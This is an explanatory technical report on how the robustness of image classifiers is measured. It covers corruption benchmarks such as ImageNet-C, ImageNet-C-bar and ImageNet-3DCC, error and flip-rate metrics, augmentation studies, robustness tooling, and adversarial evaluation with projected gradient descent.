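# Measuring the robustness of image classifiers: corruption tests, adversarial attacks and comparison with human perception

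## What a robustness score is and which tools produce one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. Robustness is how well a classifier keeps giving the right label when pictures differ from those it was trained on, whether because they are noisy or blurred, because someone has altered them to cause a mistake, or because they come from another place, camera or period. Researchers measure robustness separately from ordinary accuracy because a network can do well on clean test photographs but fail on the same photographs with fog added.

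### From a picture to a score

A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network takes this list, $x$, and returns one number $f_k(x)$ for each category $k$. Its answer is the category with the highest number:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring labels. Clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy on unaltered test images.

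Most robustness research uses two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as frog, ship and truck, and 10,000 of them are reserved for testing. The version of ImageNet used in benchmarks has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them specific breeds of dog or kinds of bird. Researchers usually test on its validation set of 50,000 photographs. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

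### Three definitions of robustness

The first definition is an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took 15 types of corruption, among them noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, and applied each at five severities to the ImageNet validation images. The result, ImageNet-C, contains 75 spoiled versions of every photograph. Write $c_s(x)$ for image $x$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, $n$ for the number of test images, $y_i$ for the correct label of image $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of corruptions is then

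$$A_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{5\,|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{s=1}^{5} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(c_s(x_i)) = y_i]$$

In principle, Hendrycks and Dietterich weight each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world. But their benchmark doesn't use these weights, so impulse noise counts as much as a change in daylight. Their main score, mean corruption error (mCE), divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network.

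The second definition concerns the worst case. Here an attacker may add any change $\delta$ to the image, provided that its size does not exceed a limit $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). An image counts only if the model labels it correctly under every permitted change:

$$A_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i + \delta) = y_i]$$

The score depends on whether the minimum is taken outside or inside the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich put it outside, so the same change applies to the whole test set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, let the attacker choose a different change for each image, and leaderboards report this version. Suppose there are two images and two permitted changes, and each change fools the model on a different image. Accuracy is 50% if the same change must apply to both images, but zero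 if the attacker can choose a change for each.

Evaluators cannot try every permitted change to an image, and Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is computationally intractable in general. Evaluators instead run attacks, which are procedures that search for a harmful change, and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. Because an attack can miss a harmful change that exists, the published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. The project's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, an index entry for scientific software, includes a small demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images. One network labels 92% of them correctly before any attack. Its score drops to 58% under projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction most increases the model's error. Two of the four attacks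 in AutoAttack, the field's standard test, search more effectively and lower the same network's score to 52%.

The third definition needs no alteration at all. Someone collects $m$ new photographs $x'_j$, labels them $y'_j$ with the same categories, and computes ordinary accuracy on them:

$$A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x'_j) = y'_j]$$

These images have no clean originals for comparison, so a lower score may come from a weakness in the model, harder photographs or different labelling habits.

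Of the three quantities, only $A_{\text{adv}}$ can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged ($\delta = 0$). A model could in principle be more accurate on new photographs, for example, than on the original test set.

### Measuring the size of a change

The limit $\varepsilon$ has no meaning without a rule for measuring $\delta$. An $\ell_p$ norm is such a rule, and two of them dominate the literature. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary distance: square the change to each pixel, add up the squares and take the root. The $\ell_\infty$ norm (l-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel, whatever happens to the others. For a grey picture of only three pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, they give these sizes:

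| Change to the three pixels | $\ell_2$ size | $\ell_\infty$ size |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 6.9 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 6) | 6 | 6 |

An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4 allows the first two changes but not the third. An $\ell_2$ limit of 6 allows the first and third but not the second. The set of all changes within a limit $\varepsilon$ is called the $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$.

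Software usually rescales brightness to run from 0 to 1, so published limits are fractions. Croce and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, and $4/255$ for $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet. Neither CIFAR-10 test is a stricter form of the other, because each allows changes that the other rules out. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, all of them can change by about 3% of the full range, giving an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, a single number can change by half the full range, which is far more than the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows.

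The norm and the limit are part of the threat model, which states what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Croce and colleagues assume the attacker fully knows the network, and they use limits from the literature that should leave the true label intact. They also call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. A slightly rotated picture can be far from the original by either norm and still look almost the same to a person.

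### One classifier, four scores

Suppose an ImageNet classifier correctly labels 80% of clean test images, 58% of corrupted ones, 2% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack at $4/255$, and 69% of newly collected photographs. A firm that films outdoors in winter would care most about the score on corrupted images. A website whose users try to evade its upload filter has to plan for the score under attack, and a developer whose customers own newer cameras would start from the score on new photographs. Calling the classifier "robust" is therefore meaningful only if the test is named, including the norm and the limit for the score under attack.

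Real networks show the same spread, though it is smaller. RobustBench lists a large network, trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with 92.23% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 82.82% on corrupted ones. The attack ranking of Croce and colleagues lists a robust accuracy of 66.56% for what appears to be the same network, since the training method, design and clean accuracy all match.

Rankings can also reverse from one test to another. The documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms compares four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest fog. An ordinary network labels 74.4% correctly, while three that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples to resist attack) label 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. The network that scores 31.1% in fog has a respectable robust accuracy of 59.53% under AutoAttack. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training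 helps on average across all the corruption types, according to the same documentation, but robust accuracy would still be a poor basis for choosing a network to use on a foggy road.

### Software by function

Corruption generators only corrupt images. The best-known package, *imagecorruptions*, covers the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and four extra ones for validation. According to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, its developers extended the original code to images of any size and rewrote the motion blur. The original benchmark also saved its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a score on freshly generated images is close but not identical to an ImageNet-C score. The package works, but its developers rarely change it. The latest listed release, *imagecorruptions 1.1.2* (Rusak and Mitzkus, 2020), came out in December 2020, and the code last changed in May 2025,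 according to OpenTrain, a third-party index of research code.

Attack libraries search for adversarial examples, but the user has to turn the results into a score. Foolbox, for example, runs an attack at several values of $\varepsilon$ in one call, and the share of failed attempts is the robust accuracy for that attack. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber et al., 2020) describes the current design, which works across three machine-learning frameworks. The newest release, 3.3.4, is from March 2024 according to PyUp, and PyPI's *Foolbox* lists PyTorch 1.10.1, a version from 2021, as the one its developers test against, so users of recent frameworks will probably need to fix some compatibility problems.

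CleverHans provides reference versions of attacks, intended as a common standard for comparison. According to its documentation, in Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans*, researchers should report the library version, the attack and every setting. This advice applies equally to the other libraries. CleverHans no longer seems to be maintained, as Ecosyste.ms records the last change in April 2024.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers a wider range of threats. PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.18* lists four: evasion (altering inputs to a trained model), poisoning (tampering with training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (recovering facts about the training data). Only evasion produces adversarial examples in the sense used above. ART is also the best maintained of the three libraries. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* reports that the version added support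 for object detectors and removed two obsolete frameworks. Cankurt, in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, dates the next version, 1.20.1, to July 2025, and Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* shows a change to the code in December 2025.

Leaderboards with stored models standardise the whole test procedure. RobustBench runs AutoAttack under set limits, publishes the ranking and lets anyone download many of the ranked networks. Croce and colleagues exclude networks with zero gradients (which an attack cannot use to find effective input changes), networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Such designs often defeat the standard attacks without being harder to fool. The code last changed around early 2025, judging by its index entry at Ecosyste.ms.

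ARES is a similar tool from a research group at Tsinghua University. thu-ml's *Welcome to ARES 2.0* describes a benchmark for classifiers and object detectors, and thu-ml's *Attacking Image Classification Models* documents its collection of robust ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks. It is unclear whether the group still maintains ARES.

Human-comparison toolboxes include people's answers, so users can compare a new model with humans without recruiting participants. The model-vs-human toolbox (GitHub, *modelvshuman*) offers 17 sets of distorted or redrawn images with human data from a vision laboratory, and a ranking of 52 models. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, released reliabilitycli with answers from 7,718 online participants on 14 corruptions. It replaces the five preset severities with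 a continuous scale of visible change, from an untouched image to one with no visual information left. It is uncertain whether anyone still maintains either toolbox.

What a user supplies to each tool and gets back is as follows:

| Tool | Goes in | Comes out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| imagecorruptions | An image, the name of a corruption, a severity from 1 to 5 | The corrupted image | PyPI |
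| Foolbox | A model, images, correct labels, values of $\varepsilon$ | Altered images, with a success flag for each | PyPI |
| CleverHans | A model, images, attack settings | Altered images | Ecosyste.ms |
| ART | A model, data, a choice of attack | For evasion, altered inputs; for other threats, the product of that attack | PyPI |
| RobustBench | A model, a dataset name, a threat model | Clean accuracy and robust accuracy | Croce and colleagues |
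| ARES | Test images, the names of a model and an attack | The result of that attack on that model | thu-ml |
| model-vs-human | A model | Accuracy on distorted images and three measures of likeness to people | GitHub |
| reliabilitycli | A model and corrupted test images | Two scores relative to people: how nearly the model matches them, and how far it exceeds them | Shen and colleagues |

### Accuracy and likeness to people

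Only the last two tools in the table use human data beyond the labels on the test images, and a more accurate model does not necessarily score better on them. In the GitHub ranking, a version of ViT-22B, a network with 22 billion adjustable parameters, has the highest accuracy on distorted images, at 83.7%. Neither it nor the runner-up, Noisy Student (82.9%), is among the ten models whose answers most resemble people's. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, ranks second for resemblance to people, with an accuracy of 70.8%. The two rankings still overlap considerably, with seven models in both top tens.

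A person and a model can also be equally accurate but make different mistakes. If each mislabels 20 pictures out of 100, both are 80% accurate, whether they mislabel the same 20 or entirely different ones. A model's robustness score may therefore rise without its vision becoming more like a person's, and a model may differ from people without being less accurate. How often each of these happens is an empirical question, and so is whether machine vision is less robust than human vision, as is commonly claimed.

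## Accuracy on synthetically corrupted images

Much of the evidence that image classifiers are fragile comes from corruption tests, and ImageNet-C is the standard one. When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it, they said that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, but they did not test any people. Their scores therefore measure how much accuracy a model loses, but not how much a person would lose on the same images.

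### Construction of ImageNet-C

The 15 test corruptions fall into four families, and each family has one further type for tuning:

| Family | Test corruptions | For tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

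Each type of corruption imitates something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise appears in photographs taken in poor light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when the camera moves quickly towards an object. Elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. A program applies these effects to the finished photographs with some random variation, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from image to image. The full test set has 3.75 million images.

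Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to say so if they do. They allow other distortions in training, along with the usual cropping and mirroring. A developer choosing between two settings can try both on the four tuning corruptions and keep the 15 test corruptions for the final score.

Later work doesn't always keep to this division, so an "ImageNet-C result" can refer to 15, 19 or four corruptions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes ImageNet-C as 19 corruptions, merging the test and tuning types. This makes little difference for AlexNet, whose average error is 78.9% over 15 types and 78.1% over 19, but it could matter more for a model that is unusually good or bad at the extra four. *BIRD* (2025) reverses the two roles. It trains "teacher" networks on the test corruptions, transfers their behaviour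 to "student" networks and tests the students on the four tuning types.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the share of images that model $f$ mislabels under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) compares this with AlexNet's error on the same images:

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

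The mCE is the average of the 15 CE values. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's error because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of images under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness. After the division, an improvement of ten percentage points counts for more on brightness than on impulse noise, because AlexNet's error on brightness is lower.

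An mCE measures a model's errors relative to AlexNet's, so it is not itself an error rate. ResNet-50, a 2015 network that is still the usual baseline, has an mCE of 76.7% but mislabels about 61% of corrupted images, a figure calculated by multiplying its corruption errors by AlexNet's published error rates. An mCE can also exceed 100% if a network does worse than AlexNet, as the small network SqueezeNet does (104.4%).

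A model can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on all images, clean ones included. Relative corruption error removes this advantage by subtracting the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Suppose AlexNet mislabels 44% of clean images and 89% of noisy ones, while a newer model mislabels 24% and 69%. The newer model's corruption error is 69/89, or 78%. Both models lose 45 percentage points of accuracy when noise is added, so the newer model's relative corruption error is 45/45, or 100%. Its lower corruption error comes from its higher accuracy on clean images rather than from greater robustness to noise.

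These invented figures are close to the real ones. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE rose slightly, from 100% to 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of progress in network design had barely changed corruption robustness itself. Relative corruption error varies widely around this average. ResNet-50 loses less accuracy than AlexNet to fog (79%) and more to JPEG compression (132%).

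The pessimistic conclusion holds for the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but some designs available in 2019 had already improved on both networks in the same experiments. DenseNet-121, whose layers pass their results directly to many later layers, has a clean error of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, but a relative mCE of only 92.8%. ResNeXt-101, a larger variant of ResNet-50, has a relative mCE of 80.1%.

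Relative mCE has its own bias. AlexNet mislabels 43.5% of clean images, so corruption can lower its accuracy by at most 56.5 points, compared with 76.1 for ResNet-50. Under impulse noise, AlexNet comes close to that limit. Some of the apparent lack of progress may therefore come from AlexNet having little accuracy left to lose.

### What a severity level means

Each severity level, from 1 to 5, is a fixed setting in the program that generates the corruption. Level 3 fog is therefore the same test for every model, and a higher level of the same corruption is usually stronger. The levels aren't matched for difficulty across corruptions, so level 3 blur may be harder or easier than level 3 noise.

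Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how strong the levels are. They applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to 5,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset for testing object detectors, and compared each result with its original. One of their measures, PSNR, depends on the average squared change to the pixels. It is in decibels, and a fall of 10 means a tenfold larger squared change. Another, LPIPS, compares how a neural network represents the two images and is meant to track visible difference. Their results for level 3 include:

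| Corruption at level 3 | PSNR (lower is stronger) | LPIPS (higher is stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.51 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 0.43 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.31 |
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.29 |

Level 3 noise causes about four times the squared pixel error of level 3 defocus blur. Which corruption is stronger also depends on the measure, since fog is stronger than noise by PSNR but weaker by LPIPS.

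The steps between severity levels are also uneven within a single corruption, and sometimes a higher level changes the image less than the one below it. For elastic transformation, LPIPS rises from 0.42 at level 1 to 0.51 at level 2, drops to 0.21 at level 3 and is only 0.40 at level 5. Frost changes the pixels slightly less at level 4 than at level 3. These values might differ somewhat on ImageNet photographs, but when accuracy flattens or rises between two levels, the cause may be the corruption program rather than the model.

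One corruption can change an image's pixels more than another and still cause fewer errors. Measured by PSNR, brightness changes the pixels more than Gaussian noise at every level, yet AlexNet mislabels 56.5% of brightened images and 88.6% of noisy ones. Within the blur family, motion blur changes the pixels more than defocus blur at every level by the same measure, but AlexNet mislabels fewer of the motion-blurred images (78.6% against 82.0%).

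Two software packages can use the same corruption name and the same five severity levels for different effects. Becker and colleagues show this for Gaussian blur by comparing the ImageNet-C version with one from image-quality research. Readers therefore need to know which package was used to interpret a published result at "severity 3". Some researchers have instead based severity scales on human perception, which this report discusses with the experiments on human participants.

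### Stability of predictions: ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures whether a classifier's answer stays the same as an image changes slightly, whereas ImageNet-C measures whether the answer is correct. ImageNet-P turns each validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames, each very slightly different from the one before. For example, the picture may shift sideways one pixel at a time, rotate, brighten or have snow added. The main test uses ten kinds of change.

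With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, and $x^{(i)}_j$ for frame $j$ of sequence $i$, the flip probability for one kind of change $p$ is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes:

$$\text{FP}^f_p = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x^{(i)}_j) \neq \hat{y}(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\right]$$

In the two noise sequences, the frames do not build on one another, so the formula compares each noisy frame with the clean first frame rather than the previous one. A classifier's flip probability divided by AlexNet's is its flip rate, and the average flip rate over the ten kinds of change is the mean flip rate (mFR).

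Flip probability does not take the correct label into account. A model that answers "toucan" for every frame of a pelican sliding across the picture has a flip probability of zero, the same as a model that answers "pelican" throughout. A low flip rate is therefore useful only if the model is also accurate.

Ordinary networks were surprisingly unstable. When the object's size changed slightly from frame to frame, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its prediction at 15.6% of steps, about once every six frames. AlexNet did so at 23.5% of steps. Stability had improved far more than relative corruption robustness, with ResNet-50 reaching an mFR of 58.0%.

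Stability and corruption robustness can also rank models differently. ResNet-18 has a better mCE than VGG-19, another older network (84.7% against 88.9%), but a worse mFR (72.8% against 66.9%). Two measures of stability can also disagree with each other. Besides mFR, Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much a model's five best guesses change order between frames. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, improved VGG-19's mFR from 66.9% to 65.1% but worsened this second measure from 78.6% to 80.5%.

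### Training on images that resemble the test

Data augmentation, which means training a model on altered copies of its training images, is one of the main ways to improve ImageNet-C scores. Researchers normally leave the test corruptions out of these alterations, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is too weak. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different alterations, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred images. Networks trained on geometric changes did much better than the baseline, while those trained on colour changes did not improve. This is probably because the training procedure overlays several altered copies of an image, and overlaid shifted copies look like blur.

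To test the idea more widely, they needed a measure of how similar two alterations are. They fed images through an ordinary trained network before and after each alteration, and recorded the average shift in the network's last internal layer. Write $\phi(t)$ for this average shift under alteration $t$. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average shift to the nearest sample in the scheme:

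$$d = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \left\| \phi(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[\phi(c)] \right\|$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample of alterations from the scheme, and $\mathbb{E}_c$ is the average over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest sample instead of the average one because a few relevant training examples are enough to keep the error low. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise was low unless the share of noisy training images was almost zero.

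They then took nine simple image changes and used each of the 512 possible combinations as a training scheme. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, smaller distance correlated with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the three exceptions. The correlation doesn't prove that a smaller distance causes lower error, but the mixture and motion blur experiments also suggest that it does.

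If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different, so Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar (written ImageNet-$\bar{C}$). They started with 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that their measure placed furthest from ImageNet-C, among them sparkles, a checkerboard of blocked-out squares and ripples of a single frequency. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would find the two benchmarks about equally hard. The average errors were as follows:

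| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds square patches of Gaussian noise to the training images, and AugMix blends several edited copies of each one. They are practically tied on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half its gain, but Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. Their ImageNet-C scores therefore give no reason to prefer AugMix, even though it generalises better.

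Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. The changes in their errors ranged from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.1, so the new benchmark isn't simply harder. But ImageNet-C-bar may still overstate the benefit of augmentation. All the schemes improve considerably on one of its corruptions, blue noise, which is conceptually similar to impulse noise although the distance measure rated it as different. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, barely below the baseline's 57.4%, and AugMix reaches 54.3%.

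Mintun and colleagues point out that the four tuning corruptions also resemble the test corruptions, so they are a poor check on whether a method works beyond the benchmark. The same objection applies to the experiments in *BIRD*, where the original networks train on Gaussian and shot noise and the final test includes speckle noise. A good result there shows that robustness carries over to related corruptions, but it is weaker evidence that it carries over to unrelated ones.

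Augmentation is still useful. A simple alteration can protect against many complicated corruptions that look like it, and adding unrelated alterations does little harm. Mintun and colleagues therefore expect broad augmentation schemes to have the best chance against unknown corruptions. Their table supports this, since AugMix and DeepAugment still beat ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar.

### Corruptions that follow the scene

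ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance. In a real street, fog hides a far building more than a near car. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. Their fog follows the standard optical model:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\bigl(1 - t(x)\bigr), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

At pixel $x$, $R$ is the clean image, $A$ is the light scattered by the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the thickness of the fog. The fraction $t$ of the object's light that reaches the camera shrinks with distance. If half the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, a quarter gets through from 20 metres away. Motion blur also depends on distance, but it affects near objects more than far ones. Defocus can leave the foreground sharp while the background blurs.

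ImageNet photographs have no depth data, so Kar and colleagues built ImageNet-3DCC with depth estimated by MiDaS, a network that predicts depth from a single picture. To test these estimates, they made two versions of 1,280 corrupted images from another dataset, one with true depth and one with predicted depth. A model's errors on the two versions correlated at 0.79. To test realism, they compared errors on their defocused images with errors on images made in Adobe After Effects, a professional effects program, and found a correlation of 0.80. ImageNet-C's defocus blur matched the After Effects images less well. Both tests used a model that estimates the orientation of surfaces, so they are indirect evidence for classifiers. The realism test also compared against After Effects images rather than real photographs.

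Kar and colleagues tried to align their severity levels with those of ImageNet-C. For corruptions found in both sets, they adjusted each level until the average structural similarity (SSIM) to the clean image matched that of ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C-bar instead matches its levels to ImageNet-C by the average error of an ordinary network. Severity level 3 is therefore set differently in each of the three benchmarks.

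The models that Kar and colleagues tested rank in broadly the same order on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, but some advantages seen on ImageNet-C shrink or disappear on ImageNet-3DCC. ANT, a method that trains a network against learned noise, has a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C but about the same mCE on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helps much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. These results fit the similarity explanation, though Kar and colleagues did not test it.

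### Recent scores and the question of saturation

ImageNet-C is far from saturated for models trained on ImageNet alone. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports mCE on all three image sets. Its method, S&D, keeps the early parts of a network that respond most steadily to corrupted images and replaces the others with rearranged copies of the ones it keeps.

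| Model and training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar | mCE, ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| AugMix with S&D | 74.9% | 68.1 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern training | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network from 2022, is the best of these, with an mCE of 53.6 on ImageNet-C. If its error on corrupted images were no higher than its 16% error on clean images, its mCE would be about 21. Applying S&D lowers its mCE to 50.7, which is still far above that level.

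The table also suggests that the problem Mintun and colleagues described persists. Adding S&D to AugMix improves mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but worsens it by 0.6 points on ImageNet-C-bar. Modern training, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation, improves ResNet-50 by at least ten points on all three sets, which is better evidence of general progress than a gain on ImageNet-C alone.

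*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent models' scores on ImageNet-era benchmarks are saturating, and offers a new set of distortions as a replacement. Pictures collected from the web include blurred and heavily compressed ones, so web-scale models have probably met many of the test corruptions during training. ImageNet-C therefore can't show whether such a model's high score comes from a general ability to cope with damaged images, familiarity with these particular kinds of damage, or both.

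*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for such models. A vision foundation model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for many tasks. Liu and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images. They applied nine common edits, including compression, blur, fog and contrast changes, and measured how far the embedding moved. Their main score is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions of an image, from 0 (no movement) to 1. They concluded that the models are generally not robust.

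Their accuracy figures look milder. They built one ImageNet classifier on CLIP, which picks the category whose name best fits the picture, and another on DINOv2 with a single extra layer trained on labelled images:

| | CLIP classifier | DINOv2 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Average loss over the nine edits | 4.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Smallest loss | 1.1 (contrast) | 0.2 (contrast) |
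| Largest loss | 9.4 (glass blur) | 4.4 (defocus blur) |

An embedding can evidently move a lot without changing the classifier's prediction. Accuracy still falls roughly linearly as the radius grows, with some exceptions. For example, CLIP's embeddings move most under defocus blur, but its accuracy drops most under glass blur.

DINOv2's average loss of 1.9 points is consistent with common corruptions now having little effect on the best web-scale models. It can't settle the question of saturation, because Liu and colleagues chose their own range of strengths for each edit instead of using ImageNet-C's levels. The losses also depend on the images. On Food101, a dataset of 101 dishes, frost lowers the DINOv2 classifier's accuracy by 9.1 points, three times as much as on ImageNet, even though its clean accuracy is higher on Food101.

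## Accuracy under adversarial attack

Corruption tests apply the same kinds of damage to every model, whereas in an adversarial attack, an attacker searches for a change to a particular picture that makes a particular model misclassify it. Normally trained networks have almost no resistance to such attacks. RobustBench lists one such network for CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

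### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for such a change. It needs a measure of how badly the network does on a picture, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy. The network's scores $f_k(x)$ are first turned into probabilities, and the loss is high when the correct label $y$ has a low probability:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x), \qquad p_y(x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

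Training changes the network to lower the loss. PGD leaves the network as it is and changes the picture to raise the loss. To do so it uses the gradient, which gives, for every number in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, describes a typical version for an $\ell_\infty$ limit:

1. Add a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every number in the picture.
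2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every number by a fixed step $\alpha$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Pull back any number that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or outside the valid brightness range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Start again from other random points, and count the image as fooled if any of the runs succeeds.

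Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, where $\Pi$ stands for the projection and $x^t$ for the picture after $t$ rounds:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Durgule uses 20 rounds, three random starts and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$. If $\varepsilon$ is 8 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, each step is 2. A pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 103 and rise to 105, 107 and then 109, before the projection returns it to 108, the highest value allowed.

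Accuracy measured under any attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack can miss a harmful change. PGD can miss one because it increases the loss step by step from its current position, so it may stop at a local maximum below a higher one elsewhere in the ball. Croce and colleagues add that a badly chosen step size or too few rounds can make a model look more robust than it is.

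There is some evidence that PGD often comes close to the worst case. Durgule recounts that Madry and colleagues, who made the method standard, found that runs from many random starting points ended at similarly high losses. But we can infer little about a model's robustness from a search that runs smoothly. In Durgule's own tests on small pictures of clothing, the average loss rose in much the same way for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies.

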